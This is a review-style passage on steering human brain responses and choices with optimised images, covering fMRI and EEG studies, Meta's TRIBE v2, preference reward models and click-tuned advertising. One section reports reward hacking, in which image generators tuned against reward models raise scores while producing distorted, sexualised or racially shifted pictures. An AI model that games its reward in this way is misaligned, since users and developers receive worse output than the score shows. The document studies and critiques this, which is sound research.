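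For each region, the team picked from 72,000 photographs the 40 with the highest predicted response and another 40 with a predicted response close to average. They also used an image generator to make 40 synthetic pictures of each kind. Six new volunteers saw all 480 pictures for two seconds each and pressed a button whenever one repeated.

In all three target regions, pictures predicted to evoke high activity evoked more than those predicted to evoke average activity, whether they were photographs or synthetic. A model fitted to eight people could therefore be used to influence activity in six others. But the synthetic pictures did not generally evoke more activity than the best photographs. The table also includes neighbouring regions where the two kinds of picture differed significantly.

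| Region | Pictures that evoked more activity |
|---|---|
| Main face region (target) | No significant difference |
| Main body region (target) | No significant difference |
| Main word region (target) | Photographs |
| Face region near the front of the temporal lobe | Synthetic pictures |
| Body region in the fusiform gyrus | Synthetic pictures |
| Face region in the medial temporal lobe | Photographs |
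| Second word region | Photographs |

The two cases where synthetic pictures beat photographs are not evidence of a superstimulus, because the team had chosen the photographs for the main face and body regions rather than for the neighbouring regions being compared. Nobody had searched the 72,000 photographs for the ones that best suited these neighbouring regions. In both of them, the chosen photographs did not evoke significantly more activity than the average ones.

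The generator's inability to draw legible text explains the result for words. It produced objects that usually carry text, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but their lettering was unreadable, whereas the photographs included legible road signs.

Average pictures are also an easy baseline to beat. Neuroscientists have known since the 1990s that pictures of faces activate the face area more than most other pictures do, and an experimenter who chose 40 face photographs by hand might have done as well as the model.

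The method worked better in volunteers whose responses the group model predicted more accurately. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that better models give more precise control. That is plausible, but the two measurements overlap because the team calculated both from the same scans. A model can score well on those scans largely by distinguishing pictures with high predicted responses from pictures with average ones, and the team measured control by the difference in actual responses to those two groups.

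### Personalised encoding models

Two people's brains can respond quite differently to the same picture. Across pairs of volunteers, the correlation between their responses to the same pictures ranged from 0 to 0.35. One volunteer's responses to two showings of a picture usually agreed more closely than two volunteers' responses did, so scanner noise can't explain all of the difference.

An encoding model for one person usually takes tens of thousands of responses to fit. The first session had given Gu and colleagues only about 2% as much data per volunteer as the Natural Scenes Dataset has. They therefore modelled each volunteer as a mixture of the eight people in that dataset:

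$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x)=b+\sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k\,\hat r_k(x)$$

Here $\hat r_k$ is the model of person $k$, and only the eight weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ need fitting. This makes good use of limited data, but the mixture can't capture a preference that none of the eight people had.

For a second scan, the team used each volunteer's own model to make pictures to activate that volunteer's main face region. They compared these with pictures from the group model and with pictures made for the other volunteers. The table gives the differences in response to synthetic pictures, in normalised units, and lists the face regions from early to late in the processing chain. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

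| Face region | Own pictures against group pictures | Own pictures against other volunteers' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| Main region (target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| Second fusiform region | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal | 0.122 | 0.134* |

Personalisation had no detectable benefit in the targeted region but did bring gains in later regions. Gu and colleagues suggest that people process the basic layout of a face in much the same way but differ more in the later steps that support recognition. This explanation is reasonable, but a test for a trend from early to late regions was not significant (p of about 0.10), and the study had only six volunteers. Personalised photographs brought no benefit in any region, and in one region they evoked less activity than the group photographs.

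### What fMRI can show about control

An fMRI experiment can show that a picture raises the average activity of a region, but not which neurons produced the rise. In this experiment, each voxel had a volume of about 15 cubic millimetres, enough to hold several hundred thousand neurons, and the team averaged over all the voxels in a region.

Averaging makes large gains harder to achieve. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of neuron $i$ to picture $x$, then

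$$\max_x\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_x\ r_i(x)$$

The left side is the highest average response that any single picture can produce across the region. The right side is the average if each neuron could respond at the same time to the picture that activates it most. Suppose half the neurons respond with 10 units to one face and 4 to another, and the other half do the reverse. Each half can reach 10, but the region averages 7 with either face. The lack of any gain over photographs in the main face region therefore doesn't mean that its neurons have no superstimuli. A picture could also greatly change the pattern of activity within a region without changing the average.

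The signal is also slow, peaking about five seconds after a picture appears, so it mixes activity caused directly by the picture's features with activity caused by paying more attention to it. This matters for synthetic faces, which often look slightly wrong. Gu and colleagues mention that such pictures are more novel and may demand more attention, which could explain the stronger response near the front of the temporal lobe even if the pictures are not especially well matched to the neurons there.

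The delay also makes it hard to run a closed loop like the ones used in monkeys. The team had to compute all the pictures before each scan, and they think this may be one reason the effects were weaker than in animals.

### Optimising without an image generator

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, optimised the image directly by gradient ascent, without a generator. They fitted an encoding model to brain responses to two hours of film clips, using about 78,000 features from many layers of an object-recognition network. To discourage fine-grained noise, they adjusted the broad and narrow waves that add up to the image rather than individual pixels, and they shifted, cropped and rotated the image slightly at every step.

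Many visual regions respond to some of the same things, such as high contrast. An image that maximised the response of one region might activate all of them. The team therefore subtracted the average weights of five regions from the weights of the target region:

$$s(x)=(z_{\text{target}}-\bar z)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ contains the target region's rescaled regression weights, $\bar z$ is the average of these weights over the five regions, and $\phi(x)$ contains the image's features. The search raises $s(x)$, which favours features that distinguish the target region from the others.

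The images looked much as neuroscientists would expect. Images for single V2 voxels had a bright patch in the part of the visual field that the voxel represents, and images for face regions contained eyes and mouths. No generator supplied the faces, so they had to come from the encoding model, including the recognition network inside it.

Shinkle and Lescroart then scanned people viewing images made for five brain regions, and report results for two volunteers. In both, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for that region, but the difference was significant in only three regions for one volunteer and one region for the other. They also made images from the averaged models of four people and showed them to four different people. Three regions responded significantly more to their own images: the early visual area V3, the body area and the face area.

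The experiment compared the images only with images made for other regions, not with photographs. An ordinary photograph of a face would also activate the face area more than an image full of buildings. The results therefore show that the images contained the right sort of content for their targets and that this carries over to new people, but not whether optimisation made them activate those targets more strongly than a good photograph would.

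### Predictions for the amygdala

The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, would be a more consequential target than the visual areas. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) synthesised images for models of the amygdala, but nobody viewed the images in a brain scanner.

The models were fitted to existing scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They predicted brain activity using features from EmoNet, a network trained to sort scenes into 20 categories of emotion. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.046 in the amygdala and 0.217 in early visual cortex. The amygdala correlation is reliably above zero across the 20 people, but it corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation in a voxel's signal. Much of the rest is scanner noise or responses to the film's sound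 and story, which the models did not include.

Jang and Kragel used an evolutionary search with an image generator to make pictures for the whole amygdala, four of its parts, and two visual regions. A classifier trained only on other people's pictures identified which of the four parts a picture was made for with 70% accuracy. When the team instead divided the amygdala's voxels into four random groups, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models had evidently captured differences between the parts that were similar across people.

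That finding suggests how the amygdala might be organised, but is far from showing that images can control it. The predicted response to ordinary photographs rose with how pleasant people found them, but also with how much fine detail they contained. Optimising an image could therefore raise the predicted response by adding fine detail, without affecting anyone's emotions.

### Small changes that move predictions

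McNeal and Ratan Murty also worked only with models, which they fitted to existing scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. These were the ordinary models whose predictions shifted greatly after changes to images that people could not see.

Models fitted to brain data still had the weaknesses of the networks inside them. The regression could have reduced this problem by giving little weight to features peculiar to one network and more to those it shares with the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that the sets of image changes to which different models were most sensitive barely overlapped, though the models predicted responses to photographs about equally well.

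They then increased the perturbation budget for each model until its prediction had shifted by a fixed amount, instead of giving every model the same budget. Robust models needed much larger changes to the image, but those changes transferred better to other models and made sense to a human viewer. Raising the predicted response of the face area made a picture look more face-like. Raising it in an area that responds most strongly to places turned people into parts of the background, while lowering it blurred or erased the scenery.

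Images altered in ways that several models agree on are good candidates for a scanning experiment because the changes are less likely to exploit the errors of one model. They are also less surprising, because anyone would expect a picture that contains more of a face to produce a stronger response in the face area.

### Guiding a generator by EEG

EEG equipment is much cheaper than a scanner and gives a reading within a fraction of a second, so it suits a closed loop better. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EEG to guide a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it into a picture.

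Their system tries to find a picture that evokes a chosen EEG response, usually the response to a particular target picture. It shows a few candidate pictures, converts each EEG recording into features, and scores how closely these match the target's features. It then mixes the codes of the best candidates and uses the generator to make new pictures from the result. The system fits a simple statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses that model's gradient in place of one from the brain.

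Most of the reported optimisation involved no live participant. Li and colleagues trained networks to imitate the EEG of ten people in an existing dataset and ran the search on those networks. In one set of runs, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.74 after one round and 0.85 in the best round. These figures are based on predicted responses, so they show only that the search works.

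Ten people took part in a live experiment. Each memorised a target picture for a minute, then looked at a series of pictures for five seconds each while their EEG steered the search. They also rated how similar each picture was to the target. These ratings, which the system did not use, rose over ten rounds. The similarity scores computed from EEG also correlated with the ratings, but that analysis left out four of the ten people because of poor recordings, and the team documented no numerical threshold for excluding them.

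The live experiment is best described as a search guided by EEG. The system looked for a response that the target, an ordinary picture, already evokes, so it could succeed without pushing the brain into any unusual state. Success means that the EEG carried enough information about a picture's content to guide the search, which is useful.

A comparison with runs steered by shuffled recordings would show how much the EEG contributed. This is particularly needed here because Li and colleagues, to keep the loop fast, skipped the usual step of removing signals from eye movements and muscles, which can be much larger than those from the brain. If people moved their eyes differently over pictures that resembled the target, the system could have used the eye-movement signals instead of brain activity.

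EEG also gives little information about where activity occurs. Each electrode picks up a blurred mixture of signals from a wide area of cortex, and quite different pictures can evoke similar recordings. An EEG experiment can show that a picture changed the timing or rhythm of activity, but it could hardly show that the picture activated the face area without also activating neighbouring areas.

The same ten people did a separate task in which the system tried to make pictures more pleasant, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The participants' own ratings guided the system, so the increase is not evidence that EEG can be used to control emotion. The starting pool of 127 pictures ranged from pleasant to disgusting, so the system could raise the average considerably just by avoiding the disgusting ones.

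### TRIBE v2

The models described so far each handled one kind of input and covered a handful of people. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts activity across the whole brain from video, sound and text. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of fMRI from 25 people and tested it on 695 others (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026). Meta calls it a "digital twin" of human neural activity and offers the code and trained model for non-commercial use (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026).

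The model predicted a new group's average response better than most individual members' recordings did, without using any data from that group. In the dataset with the cleanest recordings, its predictions had a correlation near 0.4 with the group average, about twice the figure for the median person. This is possible because each person's recording combines the group's shared response with individual peculiarities and a lot of scanner noise, while the model's output contains no scanner noise. The model can therefore predict the average better than a person's recording does, even if it captures nothing about how individuals differ.

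D'Ascoli and colleagues personalised the model by training it further on up to an hour of one person's scans. Its predictions were then two to four times as accurate as those of a linear model fitted to that person alone. An hour is much less scanning than each person had for the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the approach could make personalised images much more practical, but they tested only prediction. They also simulated some classic experiments by showing the model pictures for a second at a time, and the areas for faces, places, bodies and words appeared roughly where they do in real scans.

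In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, two researchers optimised images against the model on a single consumer graphics card. They did not show the images to volunteers. The model predicted a face-area response of 0.339 to the optimised image and 0.080 to a portrait photograph, a ratio reported as about four.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, mainly because its denominator, 0.080, is close to zero. The units are approximately standard deviations of the fMRI signal, so the prediction for the optimised image was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the one for the portrait. The comparison also used only one portrait, converted to grey and presented as a motionless video. Gu and colleagues had compared their synthetic pictures with the best of 72,000 photographs, and a similar search here might have found a photograph with a much higher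 prediction.

Some of the other images are more informative about the model than about the brain. The image made for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179), so the model does not separate the two areas well. The search could only make still images, but for an area that responds to motion it produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Earlier fMRI studies found that pictures implying movement activate this area in people, so the prediction is at least sensible.

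Allowing colour raised the predicted response of the face area only from 0.339 to 0.343, but it added a fine pink and green texture over the face. The researchers regard the texture as adversarial. Two images with nearly the same predicted response could therefore affect a real brain quite differently.

### Which feature raises the response?

An image may activate a region for a reason other than the obvious one. A picture of a surfer, for example, also contains the sea, a human body and an unusual pose, any of which could be the cause. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrainTRACE, a program built to separate such explanations automatically.

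For each of 260 concepts, the program generates pictures that show the concept, pictures of related things without it, and edited copies that remove only the concept. For "text", an edited copy might keep a road sign and its background but replace the lettering with shapes. An encoding model then predicts the response of every voxel to these pictures. The program calculates how far the average response to pictures of the concept exceeds the response to the ten related pictures that activate the voxel most, and how far the response to each picture of the concept exceeds the response to its most activating edited copy. The specificity score is the average of these two differences.

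An earlier method located concepts by finding voxels predicted to respond strongly to them. About 70% of the regions it found, including one for surfing, failed the specificity test. Choosing voxels by specificity instead cut the failure rate to 23%.

The test is strict, so some regions that failed it may still prefer the concept. There were usually 80 to 100 related pictures. If the responses to them follow a bell curve, the top ten of 100 average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a region could respond one standard deviation more to surfing than to the typical related picture and still fail. Some generated pictures were also faulty. For instance, the program struggled to make outdoor scenes without sky.

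Golbari and colleagues did not scan anyone new, but they checked the results against measured responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset that the program had not used to choose voxels. On measured responses to related photographs, the specificity of the chosen regions was 0.71, up from 0.27 with the earlier method. The edited copies have not yet been tested in people, because the dataset contains only ordinary photographs. The program can propose sets of pictures for new scans when the existing data are insufficient to decide.

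### Why a predicted gain may shrink in a scanner

The same study gives a reason to be cautious about high predictions. Golbari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the 100 voxels that best represent a concept.

| How the voxels were chosen | Predicted response to generated pictures | Measured response to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted response to generated pictures | 2.76 | 0.70 |
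| Earlier method, using photographs | 1.89 | 1.02 |
| Earlier method, with the photographs checked | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| BrainTRACE | 2.05 | 1.08 |

The columns use different pictures, so the drop from left to right does not cleanly measure the model's error. The ranking of the methods is more informative. The method that simply chose the pictures with the highest predictions ranked first on predicted response but last on measured response.

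Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when predictions are imperfect. Suppose predicted and measured responses to photographs follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$. If a photograph's predicted response is $z$ standard deviations above the mean, its expected measured response is only $\rho z$ standard deviations above the mean. Among 72,000 photographs, the 40 with the highest predictions would have predicted responses averaging about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, their measured responses would average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

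Predictions can be worse for synthetic images, because the search can leave the range of photographs on which researchers have checked the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Most encoding models also end in a weighted sum, which has no upper limit. If a feature doubles, its contribution to the prediction doubles, but neurons have a maximum firing rate and the blood supply can increase only by a limited amount.

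A group model adds another source of error, because the person in the scanner may not respond like the group. A volunteer may also look away from the relevant part of the image, and showing similar pictures repeatedly tends to weaken the response.

Researchers could test the TRIBE v2 face image by scanning people while they look at it and at the photographs with the highest predictions. If each showing gives a reading with noise of about one standard deviation, they would need roughly 230 showings of each picture for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference of 0.26 between the image and the portrait. If the real difference were half as large, they would need more than 900 showings of each.

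## Image generators optimised on human preferences and choices

Developers of image generators can optimise images on human responses without brain data. They ask people which pictures they prefer, train a model to predict the answers, and search for pictures that the model predicts people will like more. Choices are much cheaper to record than brain activity, and companies have tested some of these systems in live advertising, where they can count clicks and sales.

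### From choices to a score

Developers train a reward model on human ratings or choices to score pictures, then tune a generator to produce pictures that score higher. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the data behind three widely used reward models. For PickScore, anonymous visitors to a website typed a prompt and picked the result they preferred. For ImageReward, paid or volunteer annotators rated pictures for harmlessness, fidelity and how well they matched the prompt, then ranked them. For the Human Preference Score (HPS), annotators ranked pictures from ten generators.

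A choice between two pictures does not give either of them a number. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose picture $a$ over picture $b$ with probability

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

where $R$ is the score. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of one point means that people should choose $a$ about 73% of the time. The curve is nearly the same as the one that earlier converted weak evidence for "cat" into a forced choice.

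### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score. A more powerful method adjusts the random noise from which many generators start. This is the search that Nguyen and colleagues ran through an image generator, with a predicted preference in place of a predicted neural response:

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\ R\bigl(G(z,p),\,p\bigr)$$

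Here $G(z,p)$ is the picture the generator makes from noise $z$ and prompt $p$. A penalty usually keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise.

Developers can also change the generator itself, so that every later picture tends to score higher. *GARDO* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,p)\bigr]-\beta\,D(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights, $\theta_0$ is their values before tuning, and $D$ measures how far the tuned generator's output has drifted from the original's. The constant $\beta$ works much like a perturbation budget, but it limits the change to the generator rather than to a single image.

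The score is only a predicted response. The measured response is what people choose when they see the new pictures.

### When the score rises and approval does not

As with encoding models, a search can raise the score by exploiting the model's errors, which engineers call reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. *GARDO* uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if a generator tuned to the highest possible score is worse by the true standard than it was before tuning.

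In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro, a small image generator, on several reward models. With HPS, colours became vivid and then over-saturated, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. Rewarding images for containing the requested objects made scenes simpler and lowered their visual quality scores. Every reward they tried produced distorted pictures, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

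The team then tested whether reward models penalise such faults. If a model does not, optimising images against its score will not discourage them. The team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made for the same prompt, in which human judges had found one picture free of distortions. HPS gave the undistorted picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing. ImageReward did so in 68% of pairs, and a widely used aesthetic score in only 42%, which means it slightly favoured the distorted pictures.

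On WISE, a separate benchmark, however, the generator tuned on HPS scored higher than the original for realism (0.45 against 0.36), consistency with the prompt and visual appeal. When Hong and colleagues added a reward for avoiding distortions, realism rose further to 0.58, but visual appeal fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Under the strict definition of hacking in *GARDO*, a generator that produces some absurd pictures has not been hacked if it is still better overall.

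The damage often depends on when tuning stops. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked the training score alongside PickScore, which was not used in training. Both rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell while the generator began to add unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. Because PickScore is itself only a model of preference, this is indirect evidence about people's preferences. The tuning method also matters. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), one variant showed significant reward hacking and a closely related one did not.

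### Sexualised images and a drift towards one demographic

Abdel Magid and colleagues examined what optimising images against reward models changes besides quality. They optimised the starting noise of three fast generators for 100 steps. The prompts, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", covered both sexes, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations. The researchers then used a classifier to detect sexual or otherwise unsuitable content in each picture, and a second program to measure how much skin was visible.

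PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of unsuitable pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. Some optimisation sequences show clothes disappearing or poses becoming sexual, though the prompts included no such instructions.

The second experiment used prompts that did not mention race or sex, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The team searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and sex, such as a Black female doctor, then optimised the noise for each reward model. They classified the person's race and sex before and after optimisation by comparing the images with photographs of people who had stated their own.

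| Reward model | Non-White subjects classified as White after optimisation |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP (matches pictures to text, not trained on preferences) | 36.2% |

Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of female subjects into male ones. Subjects who were White at the start nearly always stayed White.

When the team ran the search in reverse, to lower the score, non-White subjects mostly kept their race. This suggests that the shift towards White subjects came from the reward models. If any change to the noise returned the picture to whatever the generator usually draws for "doctor", lowering the score would have caused the same shift. In tests on matched faces, HPS and ImageReward also ranked White faces highest on average, even for unflattering words such as "dishonest".

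All these outcomes were measured by classifiers rather than by people. The classifier for race used CLIP, and HPS is a version of CLIP trained further on preferences, so some of the measured shift could come from features the two models share. Shared features are unlikely to explain figures as high as 89%, particularly as the published examples show obvious changes in the person.

It is less clear whether this is reward hacking. The anonymous visitors who supplied PickScore's data may have preferred sexualised pictures of women. If so, the model predicted their choices correctly, and the problem is using those choices to measure quality for everyone. Or the model may have learned an association that even those visitors would reject. The study did not include a human comparison of the pictures before and after optimisation, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

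### Edits that appeal to models and to people

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) showed people pictures that had been optimised on vision-language models rather than on people. These models take pictures and text and reply in text, and companies increasingly use them to shop or screen candidates on someone's behalf.

The team took 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. An image editor changed each picture according to written instructions, which required the product, building or person to stay the same. A vision-language model (Gemini 3 Flash) judged the results. The first of three optimisation methods rewrote the instructions using a critic's comments. The second kept a new edit only if it beat the current best picture. In each round of the third, a panel of judges compared two versions and the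 method revised the loser. None of the three needed a gradient, so they resemble the evolutionary searches on monkey neurons more than the search on starting noise.

The edits were obvious. They added sunset lighting, lawns and patios to houses, gave job candidates business suits and smiles, and moved products from white backgrounds into furnished rooms.

In three experiments, 154 people chose between pictures online. In the first, 64 participants each made 30 choices between two of three versions of a picture: the original, a version made after one general instruction to make it more appealing, and the fully optimised version. The table shows how often people chose each version when it appeared, where chance is 50%.

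| Optimisation method | Original | One general edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's comments | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| Keep an edit if it wins | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| Two competing versions | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

These effects are much larger than the shifts of a few percentage points from faint adversarial patterns. But about four-fifths of the average gain came from the single general edit, before any optimisation. The further gain from optimisation was statistically significant only for the method that retained winning edits.

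In the second experiment, 50 people compared the final pictures from the three methods. They chose the competition method's pictures 52% of the time, the critic method's 51% and the remaining method's 48%, with no significant differences. Nine vision-language models had made the same comparisons, with much larger differences between methods. Depending on the model, they chose the competition method's pictures 54% to 77% of the time and the critic method's only 13% to 31%. The human experiment could have missed a small difference, but not one of that size. The models correctly predicted that people would prefer edited pictures to originals, but did not predict which method's edits people would like best.

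The third experiment, with 40 new participants, tested a defence. Before participants saw a pair, an image editor evened out irrelevant features, such as lighting and background, in three passes. The team estimated from a regression that people chose the optimised picture over the original about 74% of the time without this step and 55% with it. Part of the improvement came from making the originals look more like the optimised pictures, so the defence doesn't simply undo the seller's changes.

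Some of these choices were also sensible. When volunteers matched 400 originals with their optimised versions, both raters got only 11 wrong, so the subjects were usually still recognisable. But a house with a new patio offers more than the same house without one, and a buyer who prefers it has been tricked by presentation only if the patio doesn't exist. The experiment shows that visible, attractive changes sway people, but it does not isolate changes that sway them without giving them a reason for their choice.

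### Advertisements tuned on clicks

The best evidence of an effect on ordinary behaviour comes from companies that tune advertisements on clicks. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding generated images raised the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, by 2% over more than 60 million views. All percentage changes here are relative, so a 2% gain would raise a rate of 2% to 2.04%.

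In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited existing advertisements for the Chinese retailer JD.com. They first analysed more than 550,000 advertisements and found 28 visual features, such as layout and wording, that were associated with clicks. They trained a model to suggest edits, put the edited images online, and trained the model further on 68,704 pairs of better and worse results. A one-week test then covered 44 product categories and about 20 million views. Staff checked every image before it went live.

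| Source of the suggested edits | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier method, from the 2025 paper | +0.20% |
| Model tuned on clicks, standard method | +0.68% |
| GPT, not tuned on clicks | +3.25% |
| Gemini, not tuned on clicks | +5.52% |
| Model tuned on clicks, new method | +6.86% |

As with the human choices in *Visual Persuasion*, most of the gain did not require specialised optimisation. The additional 1.34 points over Gemini are also uncertain. If 2% of views led to clicks and traffic was split evenly between the versions tested, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two methods by about 0.6 points, and differences between products would add more variation. The improvement over the original advertisements is far too large to be due to chance.

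Gemini's result is odd, because it was no better than chance (49%) at predicting which of two existing advertisements had attracted more clicks. Even the team's own specialised predictor was right only 60% of the time. A model can evidently improve a poor advertisement without being able to rank two ordinary ones. Scores for visual appeal favoured the standard click-tuned model's edits over Gemini's, even though Gemini's attracted many more clicks. Zhang and colleagues therefore used real clicks to choose between edits, just as the evolutionary searches in monkeys used real spikes.

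Bu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGen*, trained a reward model on clicks for video advertisements on TikTok. TikTok showed 12 generated videos for the same product to users at random, and the team paired the most-clicked with the least-clicked. The reward model picked the better video of a pair 61% of the time.

Noise in the clicks may account for much of that low figure. A video needed at least 1,000 views to be included. If 2% of views lead to clicks, a video with 1,000 views would get about 20 clicks. Among 12 equally good videos with that many views, the highest count would be around 27 and the lowest around 13 by chance. Some of the videos treated as better were therefore probably no better than the others.

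Bu and colleagues added a second reward model, trained on human judgements, to penalise visual faults and clickbait. It agreed with human raters on 70% of pairs but with the click results on only 53%, so approval and clicks are different targets. In a live randomised test, tuning with both reward models raised the click-through rate by 2.72% and the rate at which clicks led to a purchase or other desired action by 2.63%, compared with the untuned system. The second gain matters because misleading advertisements could raise clicks while lowering sales. The value of those actions to advertisers rose by 9.61%, but the increases in the two rates together account for only about 5.4%. The team attributes the rest to larger gains among advertisers who bid more.

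Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, generated video advertisements from each user's predicted interests on a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users. Advertising revenue was up to 1.87% higher than with a system that recommends existing videos. The new videos, the personalisation and the tuning on user feedback could each have contributed to this increase, so the effect of tuning alone is unknown.

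Platforms can also get gains of this size by choosing between existing pictures. *Creative4U* (2025) reports that in month-long tests on the shopping site Taobao, a model that selects advertising images raised click-through rates by 1.3% to 2.4% over an existing selection method. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports significant gains in engagement from testing different thumbnails on viewers and showing the successful ones more often. No published field experiment appears to have measured how viewing time changes when a company tunes a generator to increase it.

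### Scoring content by predicted brain response

Some developers now offer to score advertisements and videos using TRIBE v2, Meta's model of brain responses. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a "Digital Twin" of the Brain* describes social-media posts urging advertisers to test videos this way before paying to show them, and a free Windows program that suggests cuts. *TRIBE2*, an online tool, combines predicted activity in five zones of the cortex into one "engagement" signal and offers to predict from it where a video will lose its viewer.

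*Ad Brain Scorer* groups the predictions into seven categories and rescales each to a range of 0 to 1. According to its instructions, a score above 0.5 indicates above-average engagement, but the scores are "not actual brain measurements". More predicted activity doesn't necessarily mean more interest, since a loud noise or a confusing scene also activates the brain.

In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026), Sahu and Pandey ran TRIBE, a model from the same family, on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They compared the overall strength of the predicted brain response in each second with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most. After they allowed for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.06, not reliably different from zero. Loudness did about as well, at 0.04. Predicted activity in brain areas associated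 with value and attention did no better, and videos with stronger predicted responses did not have more views or likes.

A model trained to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did predicting the same average replay curve for every video, without any brain predictions. Viewers tend to replay similar parts of many videos, such as the opening, and the trained model had learned only this tendency. Anyone who sells a brain-based score by citing such a correlation should run the same comparison.

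The study was small, and Sahu and Pandey could not rule out a correlation below about 0.14. All the videos were already popular, which makes it harder to detect a link with views. The result is still a strong reason not to use the overall predicted response to decide which seconds to cut.

Measured brain activity has a better track record. Sahu and Pandey cite earlier studies in which activity in the brain's reward areas helped predict which songs and crowdfunding projects would succeed. One of the main areas involved, the nucleus accumbens, lies deep in the brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE v2 predicts some deep structures better than chance, but *TRIBE2* uses only the cortex. Still advertisements raise a further problem, because *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) points out that silent, motionless images are unlike the videos on which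 the model was trained.

A company could measure the effect with a randomised test like the one Bu and colleagues ran, editing half of its videos to raise the predicted brain response and comparing clicks or viewing time. No such test appears to have been published, so the effect on people of optimising content this way has not been measured.

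## What a system optimising on human responses could and could not do

Companies that use clicks to tune pictures usually want to sell something. Some researchers fear that similar methods could change what people believe, or keep them watching against their own interests. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might affect an election by altering a photograph to make a politician look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy.

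Sohl-Dickstein, a member of that team, later described a broader fear in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023). Sohl-Dickstein mentioned sometimes scrolling through Twitter for two hours and wondering afterwards where the time had gone, though Twitter's algorithm only rearranged existing posts. Sohl-Dickstein said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against a future system that could generate video, audio and text live and fit them to one person's online history.

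In this argument, the experiments on adversarial images are an early warning. The small changes that mislead networks also affect people, though much less. People may seem hard to manipulate partly because nobody has had a good enough model of human responses to search for images that would influence them.

To manipulate someone with optimised images, a system would need to control what they see and have either an accurate model of them or fast feedback on their responses. The effect would also have to persist under ordinary viewing conditions and change what the person believes or does.

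### A model of the viewer, or fast feedback

Researchers have steered neurons most precisely using models built from direct recordings in animals. For people, they mostly have to rely on brain scans, which are much coarser. Models of the amygdala, the closest anyone has come to modelling emotion, predict its activity only very weakly.

A system could do without a model and learn from people's reactions. This works when a company pools millions of views, as the advertising tests showed. Learning from one person is much slower. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new picture raises the rate of some response from $p_1$ to $p_2$. At the usual 5% threshold, the number of views it needs for each version is about

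$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

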